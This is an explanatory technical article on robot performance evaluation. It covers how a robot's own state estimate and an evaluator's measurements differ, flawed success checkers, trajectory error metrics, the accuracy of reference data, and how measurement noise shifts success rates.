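# When a robot and its evaluator see different states: effects on measured performance

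## Whose view decides whether a robot succeeded?

A robot's success rate is the share of its attempts at a task that an evaluator records as successes. Researchers use this rate to rank robots, and they use the individual verdicts to choose which recordings to train on. The robot acts on a picture of the world that its software builds from its sensors and memory. The evaluator, who may be a person or a program, scores the result using a different picture.

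A wheeled robot has to stop within 20 cm of a mark on a warehouse floor. It stops where its software places the mark and reports that the task is finished. Ceiling cameras that track a marker on the robot's lid place the robot 30 cm from the mark, so the log shows a failure. Whether the robot failed depends on its actual position, which both the robot and the camera system have to infer.

### States, estimates and verdicts

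The *true state* is how the robot and its surroundings actually are, whether or not anyone has measured it. The *robot's estimate* is what its software takes the state to be (here, on the mark), and the *evaluator's estimate* is what the scoring person or system takes it to be (here, 30 cm off). The *gap* is the difference between those two estimates at the same moment. A *success condition* is the rule that defines which true states count as success, or which sequences of states for a task like shaking a bottle, where a single state isn't enough to judge. The robot's *self-report* is its own judgment of whether it met the condition, and declaring a task finished counts as a self-report. The *evaluator's verdict* is the success or failure that the evaluator records for a *trial*, which is one attempt from start to end.

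In the warehouse, the robot's and the tracker's position estimates differ by 30 cm, which isn't enough to determine whether the trial succeeded. If the tracker is exact, the robot's estimate is off by 30 cm and the trial failed. If somebody knocked a ceiling camera out of place, the robot may be exactly on the mark. The true position may also lie halfway between the two estimates, 15 cm from the mark, in which case both estimates are wrong and the trial still succeeded. The gap shows that the two errors add up to at least 30 cm, but not how much of the error is the robot's and how much is the tracker's. A small gap doesn't show that the errors are small, because both estimates can be wrong by a metre in the same direction.

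A robot and its evaluator can see different states because the robot observes the world only partially. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an environment is fully observable if an agent's sensors give it the complete state at every moment. An environment can be partially observable because the sensors are noisy or because they miss part of the state. For example, a robot vacuum with only a local dirt sensor cannot detect dirt in the next room.

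The usual way to handle partial observation is to have the robot keep a *belief state*, which Rodriguez, Parr and Koller define as a probability distribution over the underlying states. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) addresses how to choose good actions under these conditions.

Suppose the warehouse robot's belief about its position along the line of approach is a bell curve centred on the mark, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. About 95% of the probability then lies within 20 cm of the mark, so declaring success is reasonable. The probability that the true position is 30 cm or more away is roughly 3 in 1,000. One tracker reading that far away could be chance, but if it happens every tenth trial, either the belief is too narrow or the tracker is inaccurate. A robot that keeps only its best guess ("on the mark") lacks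 the information it would need to notice this. Robots that keep a full distribution usually approximate it because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, the exact belief is intractable to compute for large problems.

### The usual evaluators

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and sorts them by who or what supplies the judgment: a person, a rule written in advance, a trained model, or signals from the robot's own model.

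Written rules work best in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every object. A robot's perception can only estimate these positions. Information that the evaluator has and the robot lacks is called *privileged state*. A short piece of code, usually called a success checker, reads some of this information and returns success or failure.

Outside simulation, the nearest equivalent is a motion-capture system, in which several cameras locate markers on the robot or on the objects it handles. The system can locate the markers very precisely, but it doesn't measure anything without one, and someone still has to align its coordinates with the mark on the floor.

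People can judge almost any task, though it takes effort. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes two current ways of using human judges. RoboArena runs double-blind comparisons between pairs of *policies* (a policy is the rule or trained network that chooses a robot's actions) across seven institutions. In ArmnetBench, an on-site operator marks each trial as successful, suboptimal or failed. Wan and colleagues consider a human verdict the label closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but they found that studies rarely report how often the human judges are wrong.

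Since nobody wants to watch thousands of recordings, researchers increasingly hand the job to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text together. It gets the instruction and the video and answers whether the robot succeeded. Other software then typically uses the answer as though it were *ground truth*, the reference that an evaluation treats as the true state. That looks premature: the best of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on true successes and on true failures, so guessing gives 0.5.)

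### Why not ask the robot?

The simplest evaluator would be the robot itself. Russell and Norvig make the classic argument against this in *Intelligent Agents*. They define a *performance measure* as something that evaluates a sequence of states of the environment, and they emphasize the environment deliberately. If the agent's opinion of its own performance defined success, they write, the agent could achieve perfect rationality "simply by deluding itself that its performance was perfect". Under such a rule, the warehouse robot would score 100% on any day when its software was confident enough, and a worse position estimate would not lower its score.

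The 1995 version of the chapter *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) gives the remedy in its plainest form, with "outside observers" setting the standard of success and applying it. This is surely right, if incomplete, because a robot judged by an outside standard can't pass by being wrong about itself.

An outside evaluator can also be wrong, because it doesn't have direct access to the environment's state either. It estimates that state from cameras, a marker, or a few simulator variables. Russell and Norvig touch on this problem in a footnote about a cleaning robot. Rewarding the robot for the amount of dirt it collects can lead it to bring in dirt and clean it up again. The evaluator should measure how clean the floor is, but they concede that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. It is therefore tempting to measure the easier quantity, and the score then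 depends on how well that quantity tracks the one that matters.

Even in a simulator, where every fact about the simulated world is available, a checker uses only the facts its programmer chose. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers of three simulated benchmarks. For a task that asks the robot to place an object on a stand, one checker tested whether the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot had commanded both grippers to open. It did not test the object's height or whether the object touched the stand.

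The auditors' program had the simulated robot pick up a computer mouse, hold it above the stand and issue the command to open the gripper. One physics step later, the checker returned success, although the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm in the air. The checker had access to the position of the fingers throughout, but it used the command, which is a fact about the robot's program. For that one variable, the benchmark had reverted to scoring the agent's state, which Russell and Norvig warned against.

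There is still a case for using the robot's self-report, because a robot working in a warehouse usually has no tracker above it. Its own verdict may be the only one available when it has to choose between moving on and trying again. Wan and colleagues found that signals from the robot's own model required the fewest resources of any verdict, but the model gives a high score to any failure it does not recognise as one.

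### Eight ways a trial can come out

A trial can truly succeed or fail, the robot can report success or failure, and the evaluator can record success or failure, which gives eight combinations. A *false success* is a failed trial that the robot or the evaluator judged successful, and a *false failure* is the reverse. The robot and the evaluator can each make either error, so we need to specify which of them made it.

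| True outcome | Self-report | Evaluator's verdict | Who is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Success | Nobody | The robot parks 5 cm from the mark, and both estimates put it within 10 cm. |
| Success | Success | Failure | Evaluator (false failure) | The robot sets a stapler on a mat as instructed; the checker rejects it because it sits 5° askew. |
| Success | Failure | Success | Robot (false failure) | A cube is on its target, but the robot's arm blocks its own camera and it reports a miss. |
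| Success | Failure | Failure | Both (false failures) | The robot stops 10 cm from the mark; its map and a badly aligned tracker both put it 40 cm away. |
| Failure | Success | Success | Both (false successes) | A mouse hangs in the gripper; the robot and the checker both treat the command to open as a release. |
| Failure | Success | Failure | Robot (false success) | A peg misses its socket; the robot's joint readings look normal, and the simulator's record shows the miss. |
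| Failure | Failure | Success | Evaluator (false success) | A straw lies across the rim of a cup; the robot reports a miss, and the checker counts the straw as inside. |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Nobody | The robot drops the cube on the floor, and both judges register it. |

The stapler, mouse and straw cases come from Song and colleagues, who compared the true outcome only with the checker's verdict. The self-reports in those rows were added for illustration. The peg case comes from Bedi's *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026). The other rows are invented.

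People running an experiment see only the robot's self-report and the evaluator's verdict, not the first column, and each pairing of the two fits two different rows. The warehouse robot reported success but the evaluator judged that it had failed, which could be either the stapler case or the peg case. Agreement is no safer in principle, since a success that both judges report could be the mouse case. Telling such rows apart takes further evidence, such as a tape measure on the floor or the extra camera views that Song and colleagues rendered of each suspect scene.

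"Silent failure" has two meanings in this literature, which fall in different halves of the table. Song and colleagues use it for an evaluator's false failure, where the robot did the task but got no credit. Bedi's title uses it for trials that actually failed while the robot logged a success.

### Wrong report, wrong verdict, wrong blame

Three separate things can go wrong here, and they call for different repairs.

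A robot's self-report can be wrong. Bedi built a simulated test of this error that gave every trial two labels: a success flag computed from the robot's joint data, and the outcome according to the simulator's privileged state, which was hidden from all detectors. Among 500 cube transfers that the robot had flagged as successes, 238 had failed. That rate reflects disturbances Bedi introduced on purpose (a shifted cube, altered friction), so it does not show how often robots in general misreport. A wrong self-report does not affect the measured score if the evaluator ignores it, but it causes harm when the robot acts on it or when somebody trains another robot on the mislabelled recording.

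The evaluator's verdict can be wrong, and the published number then includes that error. The evaluator may estimate the state badly, like the tracker with the knocked camera, or it may apply a rule that differs from the success condition. The stapler is an example of the second problem, since the checker measured the angle correctly but the instruction never mentioned an angle. When Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers and rescored the same trials, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed.

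A correct verdict can also lead an engineer to fix the wrong part. Suppose the tracker was exact and the warehouse robot did stop 30 cm from the mark. An engineer who sees that miss in the log might well spend a week retuning the steering. But the steering worked correctly, driving the robot until its estimated position matched the mark. The estimate was wrong, so better steering would bring the robot to the same wrong spot.

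How far the policy is to blame in such a case depends partly on whether the robot could have gathered more information. Russell and Norvig hold that an agent cannot be blamed for failing to take into account something it could not perceive. Their example is a pedestrian flattened by a cargo door that falls off a passing airliner. They are much less forgiving of a pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking, because he could have looked. A robot that could have turned its camera towards a landmark before declaring arrival is closer to the second pedestrian. Its position estimate was bad, but its policy was also at fault for accepting that estimate without checking it.

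Sometimes a trial fails because of an error in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a policy puts a can inside a basket and lets go. The physics engine then wrongly detects an overlap between the can and the basket wall and removes it in a single step, and the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s without the robot touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. This is correct within the simulated world, since the can did not end up in the basket, but the success rate counts it against the policy. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same recorded actions and let the engine remove the overlap over several steps, the trial passed the benchmark's own check. Of that policy's 44 failures on five container tasks, 40 contained this kind of artifact, though removing it did not turn all of them into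 successes.

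## Why do the two estimates differ, and when do they agree?

A gap like the 30 cm between the warehouse robot's estimate and the tracker's can have at least six causes, and several can act at once.

### Where the gap comes from

The robot and the evaluator may use different sensors, or the same kind of sensor in different places. A single camera measures an object's direction more accurately than its distance. Suppose a camera is 2 m from a 10 cm box, which is about 30 pixels wide in the image. A one-pixel error in the box's position shifts the estimate sideways by about 3 mm, but a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by about 7 cm. If the robot's camera faces the box head-on and the evaluator's camera views it from the side, each camera's distance error lies along an axis that the other measures accurately. The two estimates can therefore differ by several centimetres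 even if the cameras are equally good.

Different kinds of sensor can disagree by far more. Zhang, Ress and colleagues (2026), in *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments*, carried a handheld device over surveyed points in a Stuttgart park and a construction hall. (SLAM, simultaneous localization and mapping, means building a map while working out one's position in it, and RTK is satellite positioning with live corrections from a base station.) On one walk of about 1 km, the satellite receiver on its own had a root-mean-square error of 14 m, because buildings, trees and an underpass obstructed the signal. Software that combined the satellite data with data from a laser scanner and motion sensors had an error of 7 cm.

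Coordinates depend on the choice of origin and axes, and a robot's map and a tracker usually use different ones. Someone has to measure the shift and rotation between them, which is part of *calibration*. An error in the shift displaces every point equally, but an error in the rotation displaces distant points more. If the robot's heading is off by 1°, its estimate of an object 5 m away is wrong by 5 m × sin 1° = 8.7 cm, and at 20 m the error is 35 cm. The robot's estimate and the tracker's measurement must also refer to the same point on the robot. The researchers placed the bottom of the Stuttgart device's pole on the surveyed points, but its satellite antenna is 28 cm from there. Comparing the antenna's position with those points would add 28 cm of error to a perfect estimate.

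Clock differences matter when something moves. At 1 m/s, a lag of 100 ms puts the two estimates 10 cm apart, but the same lag has no effect when the robot is parked. Calibration can remove a constant lag, such as the 21 ms between the camera and the motion sensor on the Stuttgart device. But clocks also run at different speeds. Shu, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *MoCap2GT*, note that a consumer-grade motion sensor can drift against a motion-capture system by more than 2 ms a minute. At 1 m/s, a drift of 2 ms a minute adds up to 2 cm after ten minutes. Evaluation software can add another mismatch. Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019), in *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM*, point out that most tools pair each of the robot's estimates with the reference sample closest in time. If the reference arrives only ten times a second, an estimate and its paired sample can be 50 ms apart.

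Drift arises when a robot works out its position by adding up its own motions, for instance by counting wheel turns. Suppose each of 100 steps carries an error of about 1 cm. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is √100 × 1 cm = 10 cm. If a worn wheel pushes them all in the same direction, the total is 1 m. An overhead tracker measures the position afresh each time, so its error doesn't build up, and the gap between the two estimates tends to widen during the trial. Zhang and colleagues measured the drift of two laser-aided systems at 8.0 and 9.2 cm for each minute away from the nearest reliable satellite fix.

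A robot and its evaluator can use the same positions but classify objects differently. Suppose a robot has to find a chair in a house with ten seats. Its recognition software classifies all ten as chairs, but the evaluator's list includes only seven because it labels the three bar stools as something else. If the robot stops at a seat picked at random, the evaluator will fail it 30% of the time, even with no error in position. A chair missing from the list has the same effect.

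The evaluator can also use later measurements to correct earlier estimates, while a robot has to act on the data it has so far. In the Stuttgart park, one system's live estimates were off by 16.2 cm. When the software recomputed the same walk from the full recording, the error was 6.8 cm. Another system's error fell from 4.10 m to 6.8 cm, possibly because its live version fixed its compass direction early and could not revise it when better satellite data arrived. A researcher who scores the recomputed path is grading estimates the robot did not have when it chose where to go. In their lecture slides *Benchmarking SLAM*, Scaramuzza and Zhang therefore ask researchers to state whether they report real-time or refined positions.

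### What the evaluator has to be able to tell apart

An evaluator can score trials correctly even if it lacks most of the information about the true state, as long as it can separate successes from failures. A trial's *history* is the sequence of its true states. An evaluator can score every trial correctly only if any two histories it cannot distinguish have the same outcome under the success condition.

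Let D(h) be the data the evaluator receives from history h, and let S(h) be the true outcome. The condition is that D(h) = D(h′) implies S(h) = S(h′). If it fails, some success and some failure produce identical data. Any fixed rule assigns both the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. If the condition holds, each possible set of data corresponds to exactly one outcome, and a rule that returns that outcome is always right.

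A correct rule then exists, but the evaluator may not use it. For example, the checker that passed the hanging computer mouse had the data to reject it.

Measurement noise makes the condition harder to meet because one history can produce many different recordings, and each possible recording must be compatible with only one outcome. Suppose a robot must stop within 20 cm and the tracker has errors of up to 1 cm. The condition fails because a reading of 20.3 cm could come from either side of the limit. Readings below 19 cm or above 21 cm still show whether the robot met the requirement.

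The condition can fail when the evaluator sees a grasp through only one camera. Suppose the task is to hold a 5 cm cube between two fingers, and a camera 1 m in front of the robot takes a single picture at the end. In one history, the fingers close on the cube. In another, the hand stops 5 cm short of it, on the camera's side, with the fingers 5 cm apart and the cube visible between them. If the cube is 30 pixels wide in the image, the gap between the fingers is less than two pixels wider in the second picture than in the first. An evaluator who can't detect that difference can't tell the success from the failure.

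A second camera at the side would let the evaluator tell the two histories apart, because the 5 cm of empty space is visible from there. A longer recording from the original camera would also work, without a better estimate of depth, if the robot then raised its hand by 10 cm, because the cube would rise in the first history and stay on the table in the second. But if the success condition requires the robot to hold the cube for ten seconds and the video stops after two, the evaluator still can't tell whether the robot succeeded, because a firm grip and a grip that slips after five seconds produce the same video.

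Redefining success as "the cube appears between the fingers in the picture" would also satisfy the condition, but the score would no longer measure grasping.

### When the robot has to decide that it is done

Similarly, a robot that has to announce when it has finished must stop only when every history that fits its sensor readings, memory and past commands is a success. Otherwise, it will declare a false success whenever one of the failed histories is the real one. The robot must also be able to reach a point where this data rules out failure, or it will either keep working forever or have to guess.

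The robot has an easier job than the evaluator in one respect, because it doesn't have to classify every history. When it is unsure, it can keep working, and it can act to find out more, for instance by tugging at the cube. But the robot has to decide when to end the recording, so it can't see the complete recording before deciding.

A robot with noisy sensors usually cannot be certain, so it has to act on a probability. If the warehouse robot's 95% belief is accurate and it always stops at that level of confidence, it will be wrong about once in twenty stops.

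The robot and the evaluator reach the same, correct verdict when both meet their conditions, apply the same success condition and use rules that fit their data. Their estimates can still be far apart. Suppose the goal is to stop beside a red bin, and the robot's map places everything, including the bin, 30 cm too far east. The robot's position estimate is then 30 cm from the tracker's, but the robot still stops beside the bin, and both correctly record a success.

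### Unbiased for one party, biased for another

Whether honest errors average out over many trials, so that the gap is not consistently in one direction, depends on what the person taking the average knows. Donley and Moore (2026), in *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations*, analyse this for two parts of a robot's own software, an *estimator* that computes the state and a *planner* that chooses the motions.

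Suppose the planner sends a robot 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, with equal odds, and the estimator does not receive the command. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint. Its errors average zero over many trials, so it is unbiased given the information the estimator has. But the planner has the command, and whenever the command is to move left, the robot is 10 cm to the left of the estimate.

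Donley and Moore's first proposition states this in general. Write the true state as X = Y + BU, where U is the command, B is its effect on the state, and Y is everything else. The estimator reports its best estimate of X given its own information. For a planner that also knows U, the average error is

B × (U − the estimator's expectation of U).

This holds if the planner can compute the estimator's expectation and the command carries no further information about Y. In the example, B is 1, U is 10 cm to the left, and the estimator's expectation is zero, which gives the 10 cm. The other half of the proposition is that the error is zero when averaged over any information the estimator already had.

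Donley and Moore apply this to an aircraft landing on a ship's deck. Shortly before touchdown the aircraft pitches up to slow down, and its camera loses sight of the deck. In their illustration the deck is out of view for three seconds, and an estimator that doesn't receive the commands continues as though the manoeuvre weren't happening. The planner can partly predict the resulting error because it commanded the manoeuvre.

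The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear how much using it helps in practice. In simulation, a model that used the planner's information predicted the errors of one such estimator with 13.4% less loss than a model that ignored it. In a separate test, however, a prediction model did 3.0% worse close to the deck than assuming an average error of zero. In 16 matched landings, the new planner succeeded 8 times and a conventional one 6 times. Only one planner succeeded in eight of those landings, the new one in five and the conventional one in three. If the planners were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 73% of the time. The landings also used an artificial estimator whose bias the researchers had built in, so they are weak evidence that using the mathematics makes a robot more successful.

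The argument also applies to an evaluator who knows something the robot doesn't, not just to a planner. Suppose half the warehouse floor is waxed, and the robot's wheels slip on wax, so it travels 10 cm less per run than they indicate. The robot can't tell wax from bare concrete, so its software subtracts 5 cm from every run, which is right on average. An evaluator who sorts the trials by floor finds that the robot overestimates its progress by 5 cm on wax and underestimates it by 5 cm on concrete. Such a pattern shows that the robot either lacked the information used to sort the trials or failed to use it.

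### Scoring a whole path

Researchers usually test a robot's localization by comparing its estimated path with a reference path and summarizing the difference in one of two ways.

*Absolute trajectory error* measures how far apart the paths are after the software has laid one over the other as well as it can. *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) gives the standard form. If p̂ᵢ are the N estimated positions and pᵢ are the reference positions at the same moments, then

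error = min over R, t of √( (1/N) Σ |R p̂ᵢ + t − pᵢ|² ),

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. The software first finds the single rotation and shift that bring the estimated path closest to the reference. It then takes the root mean square of the distances that remain.

*Relative trajectory error* measures how accurately the robot estimated its own motion, regardless of where the path lies. The software divides the path into stretches of fixed length, say 10 m, and compares the estimated displacement over each stretch with the displacement in the reference.

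Absolute and relative error respond differently to a single mistake. Suppose a robot drives 100 m in a straight line and misjudges its heading once, by 1°. Its estimate of the end point is off by 1.57 m if this happens after 10 m, but by only 17 cm if it happens after 90 m. The absolute error therefore depends on when the mistake occurred, even after alignment, which removes part of the error. The relative error over 10 m stretches is at most 17 cm in both cases. *Overlap Displacement Error* describes an extreme case in which a system updates its position perfectly 99% of the time but still has a large absolute error because of one severe mistake in angle.

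Alignment is needed because a robot with only cameras can't determine where its starting point lies in the building's coordinates, and it would be unfair to penalize it for that. *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry* (Zhang and Scaramuzza, 2018) shows how to choose what the software may fit, based on the robot's sensors. For a stereo pair of cameras, the software fits a shift and a rotation. A single camera can't measure absolute size, so the software also fits a scale. With a motion sensor added, the robot can measure which way is down, so the only rotation left to fit is the one about the vertical.

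Alignment can hide the error that matters most for a robot that has to reach places. Suppose the warehouse robot's map is shifted 30 cm east but is otherwise perfect, so every estimated position lies 30 cm east of the true one. Alignment shifts the estimates 30 cm west, which makes the absolute trajectory error zero. The relative error is also zero, because a constant offset doesn't change displacements. Now suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to goals in the building's coordinates, with a tolerance of 20 cm. The robot stops when its estimate matches the goal, which puts it 30 cm west of the goal, so it misses every time. The aligned score is the same for a shifted run and a correct run, so it can't meet the condition for correct scoring. For goals that the robot has marked on its own map, like the red bin, the offset cancels and the aligned score is the fair one.

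Zhang and colleagues found this effect in real data. In one recording from the construction hall, where satellite reception was available only at the start and end, a system's root-mean-square error was 37.3 cm in world coordinates and 8.9 cm after alignment. Alignment removed 76% of the error, enough to bring it within a 20 cm tolerance. In the park, where satellite fixes were more frequent, alignment removed between 2% and 22%.

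Fitting a scale hides even more error. A robot that estimates every distance 10% too long would still get a perfect score. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026) warns that a score with a fitted scale cannot show that a system recovered true distances. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) reports errors after such a fit, even though motion sensors carry information about scale, so its figures don't show whether the system got distances right.

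Zhang and Scaramuzza raised a more basic objection in their 2019 paper, calling the method "inherently problematic" because the software computes the alignment from the same estimate it then evaluates. They proposed averaging over all possible alignments instead of choosing the best one. The absolute and relative measures are then the same quantity when errors are small. However, this result covers sensors that cannot determine their place in the world. A robot with goals in world coordinates needs to be scored in those coordinates, without alignment.

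### How accurate is the reference?

Everything above assumes that the reference path is the true one, but its accuracy depends on the measurement method. The stated accuracies for well-known datasets differ by a factor of 100. The first four rows follow the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from *HortiMulti* (2026).

| Dataset | How its makers measured the reference | Accuracy |
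|---|---|---|
| KITTI (car on public roads) | Satellite and inertial navigation | Under 10 cm |
| EuRoC (small drone indoors) | Motion capture | Under 1 mm |
| OpenLORIS (service robot indoors) | Motion capture, or a laser-built map | Under 1 mm, or 10 cm |
| Stuttgart park and hall | Surveying instrument and static satellite measurements | Under 1 cm |
| HortiMulti (plastic growing tunnels) | Laser scanner and surveyed visual tags | Median error of 5.0 cm on landmarks held back for testing |

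These figures don't hold everywhere in a dataset. In *Place-Revisit Consistency Evaluation of Reference Poses*, Huai, Zhang and Jozkow (2026) tested KITTI at places the car passed more than once. They aligned the laser scans from two visits to measure the displacement between them without satellites, then compared it with the displacement in the reference. At the worst places, the median disagreement was 6.60 m, 4.83 m and 4.16 m in three recordings, and below 65 cm in three others.

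In the recording with the 4.83 m disagreement, displacements computed from the car's stereo cameras mostly agreed with the laser and disagreed with the reference. This suggests that the reference was wrong there, although the laser matching could in principle be at fault. The evidence is weaker for the 6.60 m disagreement, where few stereo estimates were usable. Still, the matching software started from the reference estimate in every case, which if anything should favour agreement. A localization system that was exactly right at these places would appear several metres off when scored against the reference. *Aerial-ground Cross-modal Localization* (2025) lists likely reasons for bad outdoor references, including satellite signals that bounce off buildings and incorrectly matched laser scans.

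Motion capture is far more precise, but its accuracy also depends on calibrating the markers' positions against the robot's sensors. According to Shu and colleagues, this calibration can introduce errors of more than 2 mm and 0.3°, and jitter in the marker positions adds as much as 0.5 mm and 0.1° between consecutive frames.

They also show how much a bad calibration can distort a score. They ran ORB-SLAM3, a widely used localization program, on the EuRoC recording V101. Measured against the official reference, the program's error was 40.4 mm in position and 5.5° in orientation. Measured against a reference they recomputed from the raw data, the errors were 25.6 mm and 0.45°. Three other methods of recomputing the reference gave orientation errors between 0.46° and 0.54°, so the official reference is the outlier. On another EuRoC recording, V203, the official and recomputed references gave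 nearly the same position error, and the orientation errors differed by less than 0.2°.

Whether such errors matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A motion-capture error of 2 mm is irrelevant for a robot that may stop anywhere within 20 cm of a mark, but it matters a great deal when ranking localization programs that are accurate to 10 mm. An orientation error of 5.5° has a much larger effect, since it shifts the estimated position of an object 5 m away by 48 cm.

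Some evaluations use no outside instruments. *Industrial cuVSLAM Benchmark & Integration* (2026) tested camera-based localization along a factory route of about 1.7 km and used the robot's own laser-based localization as ground truth. The testers cleared away moving objects to make that reference as accurate as possible. The test still compares one robot estimate with another, so any error the two share does not show up in the result.

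## How much does a gap change the score?

How much a gap distorts a score depends on the scoring rule and on whether the robot and the evaluator make the same errors. The calculations below use hypothetical numbers to illustrate three common rules: squared distance from a goal, a limit on that distance, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict.

### Squared distance

Suppose the warehouse robot's cost is its squared distance from the mark, and consider only the line of approach. Let x be the robot's true position and g the mark. Let m be the robot's estimate, and assume that m is the mean of x given everything in the robot's sensors and memory. The true miss then has two parts, x − g = (m − g) + (x − m), and squaring it gives

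(x − g)² = (m − g)² + 2(m − g)(x − m) + (x − m)².

Now average over all the positions that the robot's data leave open. The robot knows m and g, so they stay fixed. The middle term averages to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. That leaves

true cost = (m − g)² + variance of x around m.

The first term is the cost the robot would compute for itself, so that cost is too low by exactly the variance of the robot's estimation error. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, uses the same identity, with an arbitrary estimate in place of the mark, to prove that the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The running cost in *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also contains a squared mean plus a variance.

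An evaluator reads the position as x + v, where v is measurement noise. If the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with where the robot is, the same steps give

measured cost = true cost + variance of v.

Suppose the robot estimates that it stopped 2 cm past the mark. The standard deviation is 3 cm for this estimate and 1 cm for the tracker's noise.

| Cost | Calculation | Mean squared error | Root mean square |
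|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scored | 2² | 4 cm² | 2.0 cm |
| True | 2² + 3² | 13 cm² | 3.6 cm |
| Measured by the tracker | 2² + 3² + 1² | 14 cm² | 3.7 cm |

The self-score is less than a third of the true cost, while the tracker's score is 8% too high. Because tracker noise adds to the variance rather than to the standard deviation, a centimetre of it raises the root mean square by only about a millimetre.

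Epidemiologists distinguish these two kinds of error when they estimate workers' exposure to a hazard. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* explains that the measurement scatters around the true value in *classical* error, while the true value scatters around the measurement in *Berkson* error. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* adds that the estimate varies more than the truth under classical error and less under Berkson error. The tracker's error is classical, so its score is higher than the true cost. The robot's error is Berkson, so its score is lower than the true cost.

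The robot's error is of the Berkson kind only because its estimate is the mean given its data. Suppose instead that a person parks the robot, with a true mean squared miss of 4 cm², and the robot reports a raw sensor reading whose independent noise has a variance of 9 cm². The self-scored mean squared miss is then 4 + 9 = 13 cm², which overstates the true miss.

Robots usually estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the robot's commands and corrects the prediction with each measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says the filter assumes a Gaussian (bell-curve) initial belief and linear models of motion and measurement with Gaussian noise. The filter's estimate is the mean under those conditions, but Lee notes that it generally isn't with other kinds of noise. A biased estimate can make the self-scored cost higher or lower than the true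 cost. If the robot estimates that it is 2 cm past the mark, but a better use of the same data would put it on the mark with a variance of 1 cm², the self-scored cost is 4 cm² and the true cost is 1 cm².

The missing variance can change which plan scores best only if it differs between plans. Lee shows that with linear motion, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the robot's commands don't affect the variance. Every plan's self-score therefore omits the same amount, and the robot can act on its estimate as though it were the truth. This no longer holds when the route affects what the robot can sense. Suppose a route down an unlit aisle has a self-scored cost of 1 cm² and a variance of 16 cm², while a route past a landmark has a self-scored cost of 4 cm² and a variance of 4 cm². The aisle has the lower self-scored cost, but its true cost is 17 cm², compared with 8 cm² for the landmark route.

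### A limit on distance

Most robot benchmarks record only whether the robot came close enough to the goal, not how close it came. Suppose the robot drives until its software places it exactly on the goal, so it reports success in every trial. Suppose also that its true position misses the goal by independent Gaussian errors along the two floor axes, each with mean zero and standard deviation s.

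The chance of ending up at distance d from the goal depends on two things. Larger errors are rarer, but a ring of larger radius contains more floor. Together they give the distance a probability density of (d/s²) × exp(−d²/2s²). Adding this up from zero to the tolerance r gives

true success rate = 1 − exp(−r²/2s²).

With r = 0.2 m and s = 0.1 m, the exponent is −2 and the robot truly succeeds in 86.5% of trials. That is lower than the 95% for a robot with the same error along a single line, because error along the second axis causes additional misses.

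If an evaluator measures the final position with its own Gaussian error, independent of the robot's and of the same size, the measured offset is the sum of the two errors. Its variance on each axis is therefore 2s². The exponent halves to −1, and the evaluator records a score of 63.2%.

So an evaluator whose error averages zero lowers the score by 23 points. Out of 100 trials, it rejects about 27 true successes and passes about 4 true failures. Its noise moves trials across the limit in both directions, but there are many more true successes than true failures to misjudge.

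The loss shrinks quickly as the evaluator improves:

| Evaluator's error on each axis | Measured success rate (true rate 86.5%) |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 86.2% |
| 3 cm | 84.0% |
| 5 cm | 79.8% |
| 10 cm | 63.2% |

A tracker accurate to a centimetre is good enough for this task, and buying a better one would be a waste of money.

Evaluator noise can also raise a score when most trials fail. If the goal on the robot's map is 30 cm from its true position and the robot's other errors are unchanged, the true success rate falls to 11.3%, while the self-reported rate remains at 100%. The evaluator with the 10 cm error now records 15.5%, because failures outnumber successes and it wrongly passes more trials than it wrongly rejects.

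The formula also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The first robot has a mean squared distance from the goal of 200 cm² (100 cm² on each axis). A second robot that is exactly at the goal in 98% of trials and one metre away in the other 2% has the same mean squared distance, but it succeeds 98% of the time. Converting a root-mean-square error into a success rate therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

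A pass/fail limit also makes some verdicts much less reliable than others. *SPECOLA* (2026) measures the margin by which simulated trials pass or fail a benchmark's rule. One trial passed by 0.056 mm, and a similar one failed by 14.9 mm. A simulator will return the same verdict each time for the same final positions, but an external camera system with an error of 2 mm would pass and fail the first trial about equally often.

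### When the errors are shared

The evaluator's error in the last example had nothing to do with the robot's. In practice the two often have a common source, such as a map, a calibration or a type of camera. To see what this does, let c be the correlation between the robot's true offset and the evaluator's error on each axis. (Correlation runs from −1, where one always cancels the other if they are the same size, through 0 to +1, where they always match.) The variance of the measured offset becomes 2s²(1 + c), which gives

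measured success rate = 1 − exp(−r² / (4s²(1 + c))).

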